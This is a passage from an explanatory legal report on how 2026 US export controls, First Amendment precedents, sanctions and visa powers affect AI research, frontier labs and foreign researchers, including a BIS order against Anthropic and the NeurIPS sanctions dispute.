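The vote is only modest evidence, though. One chamber's opinion in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, was more careful than Lawler and claimed only that the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. The speakers were also mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in data centres. BIS's past statements about cloud services and potential access are a stronger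 reason to doubt that the June order was lawful.

If the bill became law, a similar order would be much easier to defend. The text that passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, applies to a "foreign person" from any country, although a cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that it was aimed at people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It could even apply to the Canadian tester in San Francisco, if the model she was testing ran in a data centre in another city. The bill was still before the Senate Banking Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it has not become law.

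### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and under the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions. The emergency-powers law exempts "informational materials" such as publications, and Legion argued that this protected the model's output.

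Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. So no court has decided whether using a model over the internet is an export, whether a model's answer can be controlled technology, or whether the department may use a rule about military intelligence against every foreigner in the world.

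### The idea of barring foreign employees

Before officials sent the letter to Anthropic, members of the administration had floated barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, cited by Just Security. Objections from the industry reportedly kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. The evidence is thin because it comes from one outlet and no draft of the ban is public.

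The letter to Anthropic revived the industry's fears because it briefly imposed on one company's foreign staff a restriction that officials had proposed for foreign staff across the industry. According to The State of AI's account of The Information's reporting, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

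A ban on foreign nationals would affect fewer people than some critics claim. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban would lock out most engineers. But many of those foreign-born engineers may be American citizens, and the June letter did not apply to green card holders either.

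Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It complained that the June order came without such a process and without written technical evidence.

### Government approval after June

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the request of the government, which issued no public export order. OpenAI did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release in July. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, limited which customers could use the model first and mentioned no restriction on the company's foreign staff.

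The executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration finished the framework in early August but decided not to publish it.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the framework voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, reached much the same conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Kessler's testimony supports this view. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our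 disposal" to limit the spread of models.

A separate Just Security article predicts that courts would quickly block any mandatory licensing system not authorized by statute. Courts have had little opportunity to do so, because when a company agrees to an informal request, there is nothing for a court to review.

As of early December 2026, no second export order against an AI model was publicly known. However, BIS sends "is informed" letters privately, so another company could have received one.

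## Published research, and whether licensing knowledge restricts speech

Most academic AI research needs no export licence, because the regulations exempt published information and the results of research meant for publication. The knowledge still controlled is mostly what companies keep secret. Restricting even that knowledge faces a First Amendment objection, because an engineer who needs a licence to explain something to a colleague can't speak without the government's permission.

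### The two exemptions

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats unclassified technology or software as published, and therefore exempt, once someone has made it available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference open to anyone interested is enough. The exemption in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, if she intends it to become public on acceptance. Files that let a machine produce gun parts, and some encryption software, remain controlled even when they are online.

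The other exemption is for fundamental research. This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. If they intend to publish, their results are exempt from the start, so they can discuss half-finished work with foreign colleagues. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exemption applies even if no journal accepts the paper. Companies as well as universities can use it.

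For example, suppose the Beijing applicant gets his visa and works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He and his supervisor find a pattern of activity that appears inside an open model just before it gives a deceptive answer. They plan to publish the finding, so the supervisor can tell him everything without a licence. If a frontier laboratory made the same discovery and kept it secret to stay ahead of its rivals, the finding would be subject to the regulations, and explaining it to him during a summer job would be a deemed export to China. Most interpretability findings are probably not on the control list, though, so a laboratory that loses the exemption usually has to make a legal check but can still work with him.

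| Situation | Subject to the export regulations? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher emails a draft to a co-author in Beijing before submitting it to a journal | No | Drafts meant for publication count as published |
| A company gives a student a secret chip design for a project whose results he will publish | The design is; the results are not | The research exemption covers what the research produces, not controlled information that goes into it |
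| A sponsor may delay a paper briefly to protect a patent | No | The regulations allow this kind of review |
| A sponsor may veto any paper | Yes, until the veto ends | The researchers are not free to publish |

### How research loses the exemption

A project can lose the exemption halfway through if the laboratory decides to keep a result secret. The result then becomes subject to the regulations, and a foreign colleague who was free to read the notes before may now need a licence, though he will still remember what he has already read.

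Researchers can also lose the exemption by accepting someone else's review before publication. The regulations permit patent checks, a sponsor's check that a paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own confidential information, federal agencies' review of their scientists' work, and voluntary submission to the US government. They don't list a company's internal review for dangerous content. If a safety committee can stop a paper that might help someone build a weapon, the researchers are arguably not free to publish, and the exemption may not apply until the committee approves. A laboratory that screens its papers for danger could therefore have more trouble with export law than one that publishes everything.

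Under Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's guidance, *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption*, the exemption for fundamental research also depends on accepting no citizenship-based restrictions on the research team. A university that agrees to a sponsor's demand for an all-American team may have to keep the results from foreigners elsewhere on campus. The regulations are more lenient than this guidance when the government pays for the research and imposes the limit itself. The results still qualify for the exemption if the team complies with the government's security controls and remains free to publish.

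This provision may soon matter more. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American universities, announced that it would bar its grantees from collaborating with organisations on the government's restricted-party lists. *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that many of these organisations are Chinese. The ban applies to institutions, so a Chinese student at an American university could stay on a project. The results should remain exempt if the grantees comply and can publish freely.

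### Is a licence a restraint on speech?

The constitutional argument against licensing has three premises: technical explanations and code are speech; requiring a licence before someone speaks is a prior restraint (a rule or order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards); and the government needs an exceptionally strong justification to impose one.

A dispute over encryption software in the 1990s tested whether code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials classed the program as a munition and told him he needed a licence to export the source code, instructions in English and an academic paper about the method. They dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one,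 in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. Judge T.G. Nelson, who dissented, thought source code was more like a building tool, because most people who obtain an encryption program want to encrypt messages, not read the code.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor so that a larger panel could rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding precedent that code is speech. Before the rehearing, the government changed its rules to exempt publicly available encryption source code, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

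The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is safer to cite. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained such code, but said the electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled software. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

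The ruling was only a partial victory for Junger, because the court also held that judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The court described a standard called intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harm is real and that the rule would materially reduce it. This is much easier than justifying a prior restraint. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider the amended rules.

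The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion is still the most useful analysis of licensing as a prior restraint. Courts distrust licences for speech because applicants censor themselves to please officials, and because a vague power to refuse can hide abuse. The Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires licensing schemes to have a short, fixed deadline and prompt review by a court. The encryption rules had neither, because the 90-day deadline no longer applied if officials referred the application to the President, and courts could not review a refusal. The deadline still has that gap, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute for challenging federal agencies in court, although judges can still hear constitutional claims.

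The present rules are easier to defend in one respect than those Bernstein challenged, which restricted publication itself. Under the current definition of "published", an author can put almost any unclassified civilian technology online without asking BIS. She mainly needs a licence to share it with selected foreigners while keeping it from everyone else. A company that wants to show a trade secret to one engineer is a less sympathetic plaintiff than a professor who wants to publish his work.

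The exemption for published research also weakens the security argument for licensing. A researcher may publish a new training method, which lets the Chinese military read it, but may need a license to share the same method privately with one Chinese colleague. Licensing therefore protects only knowledge that its owner already wants to keep secret.

### When the government may stop publication

The government has persuaded a judge to stop a technical publication at least once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts. Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think readers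 could build one in a basement.

Morland replied that his information was already public. Warren found that some of the vital concepts were not, and added that it took expertise to pick out the relevant facts and put them together. He reasoned that wrongly suppressing the article would seriously damage press freedom, but people could correct that error later, whereas wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war.

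The comparison would justify too much, though it appeals to anyone who fears that AI will help people make weapons. If a small chance of catastrophe were enough to stop publication, the government could block almost any technical article. The case also gives little support to export licensing, because the government relied on a statute written specifically for atomic secrets, objected to particular passages and had to convince a judge, whereas BIS can refuse a licence without going to court. The order did not keep the secret for long. According to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, newspapers published the information, the government gave up and the magazine ran the article that November.

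### The government's reply

The government mainly replies that it is controlling the transfer of a capability and that any effect on expression is incidental. In *Bernstein*, it argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because code can operate a computer without informing anybody. The majority answered that code keeps some protection even though it is also useful. It also predicted that computers would soon obey spoken commands, which they now do. Under the government's theory, an English sentence typed into a chatbot would also be a device for operating a machine.

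The government also presented the encryption rules as a general law, like a building code that happens to apply to a newspaper's printing plant. That description is reasonable for controls on chips and machine tools, but it fits the control on "technology" poorly, because the regulations define technology as information, which people transfer mainly by communicating it.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) helps the government more. American activists wanted to teach members of the PKK, a Kurdish group the State Department had designated a terrorist organisation, how to petition the United Nations and settle disputes under international law. A federal statute made it a crime to give such a group training or expert advice. The Court rejected the government's claim that the statute regulated only conduct, and applied a stricter test than the one in *Junger*,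 but the government still won, six to three. The majority deferred to the judgement of Congress and the executive that even peaceful help could free a terrorist group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate.

The government can therefore sometimes forbid Americans to teach foreigners a skill, even though teaching is speech. But the Court stressed that the activists remained free to say what they liked independently of the group. A ban on teaching AI methods to a Chinese military laboratory would be fairly close to *Holder*, while requiring a licence to explain them to the Canadian tester would be much further from it, because nobody has linked her to a hostile organisation. The statute in *Holder* was also a criminal ban, so the Court did not have to consider whether officials had too much discretion over whom to license.

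### Conversations, answers and weights

These precedents protect conversation between colleagues better than anything else a laboratory might share. The *Bernstein* majority considered Bernstein's English instructions for his program even closer to the core of the First Amendment than the code itself. It also noted that the right at stake was his right to speak, so it did not matter that some of his listeners were foreign. An engineer who explains to the Canadian tester how her team filters training data is plainly speaking, and her explanation does not operate any machine. After *Holder*, though, a court could still uphold the licence requirement if the government had good evidence of danger.

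A model's answer reads like speech, but it is unclear whose speech it is. The model has no constitutional rights, and its developer shaped its general behaviour through training but did not choose the particular words. A user in the United States might have a stronger claim, based on her own right to receive information. The content probably matters too. A paragraph about how viruses spread is easier to defend than a working program for hacking a bank, which the government could call a tool.

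Weights are the hardest to defend as speech. Both appeals courts protected source code because trained people read it, but nobody reads billions of numbers as an explanation. People mostly obtain weights to run the model, so weights resemble object code, and the *Bernstein* majority expressly left open whether object code deserves protection. The best counterargument is that researchers exchange weights to share results and that interpretability researchers study them directly. A court might accept this for a small model that accompanies a paper but would be harder to persuade about an unreleased frontier model. Rozenshtein also found the government's authority under the export statute strongest for weights, so a licence requirement for them would be the most likely to survive a challenge.

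### Sanctions and "informational materials"

Sanctions, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers, can also restrict research by forbidding Americans to deal with certain people, organisations or whole countries. Most are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the President block the import or export of "informational materials", such as publications, films and artworks. People can therefore send published papers between the United States and Iran despite the sanctions. The exemption does not help a company share a secret training method, because it does not limit BIS's separate powers and excludes material that export law controls for national security.

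OFAC has traditionally applied the exemption to finished works, not to services that help produce them. This is awkward for journals, whose reviewers and editors improve papers before publication. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that OFAC once ruled that journals needed permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, but reversed the ruling in 2004. The reversal allowed the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to continue reviewing and editing papers from countries such as Iran and Cuba.

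OFAC later made a similar argument about a conference. In 2022 it refused to let the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, a New York nonprofit, host Lebanese politicians who were under sanctions at an event in Beirut, arguing that giving them a platform was a "service", according to Reason. The foundation sued with the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2023, and the parties later settled (*Knight Institute and Foundation for Global Political Exchange Settle Case*). In November 2024 OFAC accepted that merely hosting a speech is not a prohibited service. WorldECR's *OFAC reverses stance on conference sanctions after free speech challenge* (2024) notes that this applies only if no financial transactions or services are involved. Just Security's *Treasury's Reversal on Sanctions Authority Is a Victory for Free Speech* praises the outcome, but it was written by people who work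 with the two organisations that brought the case. The settlement does not bind other courts.

### The NeurIPS dispute

A similar problem arose at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference run by a foundation in California. Its new handbook, released on 23 March 2026, barred submissions from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a Treasury search tool that covers several lists. The rule effectively excluded the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). Export law did not require this, since a manuscript submitted to an open conference for publication already counts as published.

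Chinese organisations retaliated within days. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the China Computer Federation called on researchers on 25 March to stop submitting papers to the conference or working for it. Two days later, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers as qualifying work in its funding programmes.

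NeurIPS apologised the same day, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers and admitting that the search tool covered far more restrictions than it had to follow (NeurIPS, 2026). Baptista reported for Reuters that the limits now apply only to the list of Specially Designated Nationals, or SDNs, with whom Americans generally may not do business. The summary attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) wrongly places Huawei on that list. Huawei and SMIC are on a separate Treasury list that restricts investment in them, so the corrected rule allows them to submit papers.

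The conference still refuses papers from SDNs and from anyone it reasonably believes to be affiliated with one. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* describes peer review, editing and publishing as services that sanctions law strictly prohibits. This is a cautious interpretation, because the exemption for informational materials gives NeurIPS a reasonable argument that it could at least publish a finished paper. Reviewing and editing are riskier, because OFAC's 2004 reversal concerned embargoed countries, not SDNs, and its 2024 letter concerned speeches. NeurIPS could ask OFAC for permission. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that the handbook should have said whether NeurIPS had tried.

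## Refusing entry: the government's power over visas and the border

Courts give the government much more freedom to decide which foreigners may enter the country than to decide what people may say, so a Chinese researcher can publish in an American journal and still be unable to enter the United States. Under the plenary power doctrine, decisions about entry belong to Congress and the President, and judges review them only lightly. Challengers have nevertheless won several recent visa cases, mostly because officials skipped required steps or used a power that Congress had not given them.

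### How plenary power developed

The doctrine began with Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer who had lived in San Francisco for about 12 years. In 1887 he visited China with an official certificate that entitled him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates while he was sailing back, and officials refused to let him land. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the refusal in 1889. It reasoned that a country that could not exclude foreigners would be partly controlled by other powers, and that courts had to accept Congress's judgement about whom to keep out.

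In *Knauff* (1950), officials had excluded Ellen Knauff, the German-born wife of an American citizen, on secret evidence and without a hearing. The Court held that a foreigner seeking entry can claim only the procedure that Congress has chosen to provide. In *Mezei* (1953), it applied this rule to Ignatz Mezei, who had lived in Buffalo for 25 years before going abroad to see his dying mother. Officials excluded him on his return, again on secret evidence, and held him on Ellis Island because no other country would take him. The Court ruled, five to four, that he had no right to a hearing.

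The Court has never overruled these decisions, but it has softened the rule for residents. In *Landon v. Plasencia* (1982) it held that a permanent resident returning from a short trip has a constitutional right to a fair procedure. The green-card holder would therefore have this right when she returns from visiting her parents in Beijing, while the Beijing applicant, who has never lived in the United States, has no such right.

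Under a rule called consular nonreviewability, courts normally cannot review a consular officer's refusal of an individual visa application. Judge Sorokin (2026) explained in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that courts can still hear a forward-looking challenge to a policy that officers must apply, and can decide whether the President has exceeded the authority Congress delegated to him. Courts can also hear claims by Americans whose own constitutional rights a refusal affects, but they then apply the undemanding *Mandel* test, which requires only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for the refusal.

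### Refusing or revoking one person's visa

The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits giving a visa to anyone an officer reasonably believes is coming to violate or evade the laws on exporting goods, technology or sensitive information, even if this is only an incidental purpose of the trip. The officer doesn't need a conviction or evidence of a past attempt, but the belief must be about the applicant's own plans, so his nationality or subject should not be enough. However, the State Department keeps a list of sensitive technologies, and officers can send applications from people in those fields to Washington for a security review. A student can lose his place if the review takes too long, even if he eventually gets the visa.

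A student who plans to do only publishable research has a good answer to this charge. Export law exempts the results, so he does not evade it by taking them home. But he can make this argument only to the officer, because he cannot take it to court.

Officers often have an easier ground for refusing a student, who must show that he intends to leave after his studies. This is hard to show if he wants a job at an American AI laboratory. The Act also lets the Secretary of State exclude people on foreign-policy grounds, which the State Department has invoked against researchers who work on online content moderation.

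The State Department can revoke a visa at any time, at its discretion. Courts may review the decision only if the government tries to deport the person on that ground alone. A visa is permission to travel to the border and ask to enter, while a separate legal status governs the stay, so revocation does not automatically end a student's right to stay. But it can make the student deportable, and it prevents a student who leaves from returning.

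In April 2025 the government went beyond revoking visas and cancelled thousands of students' records in SEVIS, the federal database that tracks their status. The students argued that this made their presence in the country illegal. After they sued, a government lawyer said officials had begun restoring more than 4,700 records, according to CBS News' *Federal judge stops Trump administration from terminating certain international students' legal status*. Judge Jeffrey White nevertheless blocked further cancellations on 22 May because he feared the government would otherwise resume them. Cole (2025) reports in *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from ending legal status for foreign students* that White found the cancellations probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without adequate reasons.

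Six days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". Rubio did not define these fields, but AI would be an obvious candidate. The Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group, objected in *Trump's New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans' Core Values* that the State Department had not explained its grounds for revoking visas. The group wrote of tens of thousands of affected people, although Rubio had given no number. In August 2025 President Trump declared, by contrast, that the United States would admit 600,000 Chinese students, but his remark did not limit the department's power to revoke any of their visas.

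### Section 212(f) and *Trump v. Hawaii*

Section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets the President suspend or restrict the entry of "any class of aliens" whenever he finds that their entry would be detrimental to American interests. A suspension can last as long as he considers necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the broadest use of this power it had yet considered by five votes to four in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018).

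The case concerned Trump's third attempt at a travel ban. His first order, in January 2017, suspended entry from seven mostly Muslim countries for 90 days, and courts blocked it within weeks. He replaced it with a second order covering six of them, and courts blocked that too, although the Supreme Court let part of it take effect. Officials then assessed how well every country shared information about its travellers. In September 2017 Trump restricted entry from eight countries: Chad, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Somalia, Syria, Venezuela and Yemen. The terms varied by country; Iranian students could still come, but Syrians could not come at all. The order exempted permanent residents and allowed waivers in cases of hardship.

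Hawaii, whose state university recruits from some of these countries, challenged the order along with a Muslim association and three people who had relatives abroad. They argued that Trump had exceeded his powers under section 212(f), that the order broke a statutory ban on discrimination by nationality, and that its real purpose was to exclude Muslims, contrary to the First Amendment's ban on favouring one religion over another. As a candidate, Trump had called for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States".

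Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, rejected the first argument because the statute requires only a finding that entry would be detrimental. He doubted that the President even had to explain the finding in enough detail for a court to review it. Trump's order ran to 12 pages, whereas President Clinton had suspended the entry of Sudanese officials with a one-sentence explanation. Roberts also held that people of one nationality can form a "class" even if some of them pose no risk, and that the President need not set an end date. The ban on nationality discrimination did not help the challengers because it applies only to issuing immigrant visas, which are for people who want to settle permanently, not to the earlier question of who is admissible.

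On the religion claim, Roberts wrote that the government would have won under the *Mandel* test alone. He assumed, without deciding, that the Court could go slightly further and apply rational basis review, under which a policy must be plausibly related to a legitimate aim. Judges could then consider Trump's statements about Muslims, but had to uphold the order if it could reasonably be understood to rest on some other justification. Roberts found one in the worldwide review of information-sharing.

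Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented in *Trump v. Hawaii*, arguing that a reasonable observer would conclude that hostility to Muslims had motivated the order. She accused the majority of repeating the "dangerous logic" of *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision that allowed the internment of Japanese Americans. Roberts replied that *Korematsu* was wrong but irrelevant, since it concerned the forced relocation of citizens because of their race. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, questioned whether officials were really granting waivers. In the first month they had approved two for 6,555 eligible applicants, though the number rose later. If officials rarely granted waivers, Breyer thought, the claim that the order was about security would be much weaker.

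### A ban on AI researchers from one country

Under *Trump v. Hawaii*, the President could probably suspend the entry of Chinese nationals who work on advanced AI. He would need to find that their entry was detrimental to US interests, and could cite the theft of trade secrets. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion describes a precedent for combining nationality with occupation, a 2014 order in which President Obama suspended the entry of Russians working in industries such as energy, engineering and defence. Most foreign researchers first come on temporary visas, so the ban on discrimination in immigrant visas would not protect them. Showing that the order excluded thousands of harmless people, or that many of them wanted to make AI safer, would not help challengers, because the Court refused to require a close fit between the class and the danger.

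Such an order would be easier to defend than the travel ban, because it would raise no question about religion. Opponents could argue that it reflected hostility to Chinese people, but under rational basis review the government would win if a judge could see a plausible link between the order and protecting technology. The Court expressly took no view on whether the travel ban was sound policy, so its decision is not evidence that a nationality ban would improve security.

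The President's power still has limits. Roberts assumed that section 212(f) does not let the President override other provisions of the Act. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Blocked From Enforcing Asylum Limits for Migrants* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington enforced such a limit in April 2026, ruling that a proclamation could not take away the right to apply for asylum. Section 212(f) concerns entry, so it also gives the President no direct power over what a Chinese engineer already in San Francisco may work on.

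An order aimed at one employer would be riskier for the government. In June 2025, during a wider dispute with Harvard, Trump suspended the entry of foreign students bound for the university. Judge Allison Burroughs blocked the order, finding that it was probably retaliation for Harvard's exercise of its First Amendment rights. If a laboratory criticised the government and its foreign recruits then lost their visas, the laboratory could make a similar argument.

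### Measures since 2020

| Measure | Who it affects | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043, 29 May 2020 | Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" | No expiry date; President Biden left it in force |
| Revocations announced on 28 May 2025 | Chinese students, including those in "critical fields" | The State Department keeps its power to revoke visas |
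| $100,000 H-1B payment, 19 September 2025 | Employers seeking new H-1B visas for skilled workers abroad | Courts have blocked collection; appeals are pending |
| Proclamation of 18 September 2026 | The same employers, until 21 September 2027 | A court blocked collection under this one too |
| Limit on length of stay, 17 July 2026 | Foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists | A court annulled it on 16 November |
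| J-1 inquiry, October 2026 | Nine universities that host exchange visitors, including Harvard | An investigation, which does not itself cancel any visas |

Proclamation 10043 is the closest existing measure to a ban on Chinese AI researchers. Trump issued it under section 212(f) to stop China from using students to acquire technology for its armed forces. It bars Chinese nationals from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they receive funding from an institution that supports military-civil fusion, or have worked, studied or done research at one. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt, as are people in fields that officials judge would not contribute to that policy.

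The proclamation is narrower than a nationality ban because it depends on a person's history, but the test is still crude. A link from years ago counts as much as a current one, and the proclamation does not name the institutions. A student who took a first degree at a university with a military laboratory may have had nothing to do with the laboratory. After *Trump v. Hawaii*, though, such objections have little chance in court.

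The October 2026 inquiry concerns J-1 visas, which many visiting researchers use. Harvard Magazine's *Judge Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas* reports that officials announced an investigation into alleged fraud in Harvard's J-1 programme after a hearing in the university's lawsuit over its right to enrol foreign students. Universities need the State Department's approval to sponsor exchange visitors. A university that lost this approval could not invite researchers of any nationality on J-1 visas, even if no officer had refused a visa.

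### The $100,000 payment

The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign specialist for up to six years. Congress has capped new H-1B visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, but universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt. Employers used to pay between $960 and $7,595 in fees for each petition. In September 2025 Trump, relying mainly on section 212(f), added a $100,000 payment for workers outside the country. He argued that companies were using the programme to replace Americans with lower-paid foreign workers.

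The $100,000 payment could affect who works on AI, although it was not a measure against espionage. A frontier laboratory can afford it much more easily than a university or a small safety-testing organisation. The Secretary of Homeland Security can also exempt a person, a company or an industry in the national interest, so a well-connected laboratory might not have to pay. Employers had paid for more than 700 petitions by September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Rule Until 2027*.

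Courts have disagreed about whether the payment is lawful. In December 2025 Judge Beryll Howell ruled for the government in a case brought by the Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities (AAU). According to the AAU, she relied on what she considered a straightforward reading of the President's broad power over entry. In June 2026 Sorokin ruled for 20 states in a separate case. He accepted that the payment worked as a restriction on entry, but found that it was also a tax. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Congress must clearly indicate when it is delegating that power, but a statute about "restrictions" on entry does not mention taxes.

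Sorokin was also troubled by how far the government's reading of section 212(f) would go. Under it, he wrote, the President could demand a tenth of a company's equity in return for a visa. Under Sorokin's conclusion, the President may be able to keep a foreign researcher out altogether but not charge her employer for letting her in, because Congress delegated the first power but, in his view, not the second.

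An appeals court refused in July to suspend Sorokin's ruling. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that the court did not decide the appeal but found that the government had not made a strong case that it would win. The administration extended the payment for another year anyway. On 30 September a judge in California, Haywood Gilliam, blocked its collection under both proclamations. He objected that the agencies had considered no alternatives and had not invited public comment before charging it. The Justice Action Center, which represents some of the plaintiffs, notes that he did not decide whether the payment was a tax.

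In October officials began approving some petitions without the payment, according to the Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*. Employers can't rely on these approvals for long-term planning, because the government has appealed both rulings and the Chamber of Commerce's appeal against Howell's decision was still pending in July, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The Department of Homeland Security is also pursuing a separate fee of about $103,000. This fee would apply to nearly everyone who gets a new visa under the annual cap, including people already in the country, according to *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026).

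### Why challengers often win on procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to explain their decisions, consider reasonable alternatives and usually invite public comment on new rules. The President is not an agency, so the Act does not apply to him, which makes a proclamation harder to challenge in court than a departmental rule. Challengers sue the departments that carry out the proclamation instead, but these suits work only if the proclamation goes beyond what Congress delegated to the President or leaves the departments some discretion.

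The dispute over students' length of stay involved an ordinary departmental rule. Foreign students can normally stay for as long as their course lasts, under a system called duration of status. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security decided to limit students and exchange visitors to four years unless they obtained an extension. Quaggin (2026), in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*, reports that the department called the existing system a "loophole" that let people stay indefinitely without routine oversight. Most doctorates take longer than four years, so most doctoral students would have needed an official's permission to finish. The rule also restricted changes of subject, which could have stopped a physics student from moving into AI.

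University associations and unions sued in August. Judge F. Dennis Saylor suspended the rule on 14 September, just before it was due to take effect, and struck it down on 16 November as arbitrary and capricious. According to the National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*, he found that the department had not properly weighed the costs, considered improving SEVIS, which already tracked the same students, or explained how extension applications would prevent fraud. He also found too little evidence for the department's claim that the rule would protect national security.

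Saylor also warned that officials could use their power over extensions to punish people "whose viewpoints or research are disfavored", according to Higher Ed Dive's *DHS' 4-year cap on student visa stays struck down by federal judge*. A doctoral student who depended on an extension might avoid a thesis that embarrassed the government, even if no official threatened her.

Saylor also held that Congress had not authorised the limits on changing subjects or taking a second degree at the same level, and the department cannot fix that by explaining the limits better. It could, however, try again with a four-year limit if it did more analysis. The travel ban shows that trying again can work. The government lost in court over two hurried orders, then carried out a worldwide review and won with the third.

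On 2 December the Senate voted 46 to 52 against taking up a resolution to disapprove the rule. Singh explains in *US student visa* that the resolution, if enacted, would have barred the department from issuing a substantially similar rule without new permission from Congress. The vote did not revive the annulled rule, and duration of status remains in force unless the government wins an appeal.

### The student in Beijing

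The Beijing applicant's first problem may be his previous education. If he studied at a university that supports military-civil fusion, Proclamation 10043 could bar him even though he has never worked on a weapon. He might be exempt if officials decided that safety research was of no use to the Chinese military, but this would be hard to argue, because methods for making a model follow its developer's instructions would also be useful in a military system.

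Even if he had studied elsewhere, a consular officer could still send his application to Washington for a security review, or doubt that he would go home after his doctorate. If the officer refuses him on security grounds, the law doesn't require the officer to tell him which provision was the basis for the refusal. He can apply again but cannot appeal to a court. His prospective supervisor might be able to sue as an American who wants to work with him, but the court would apply the *Mandel* test.

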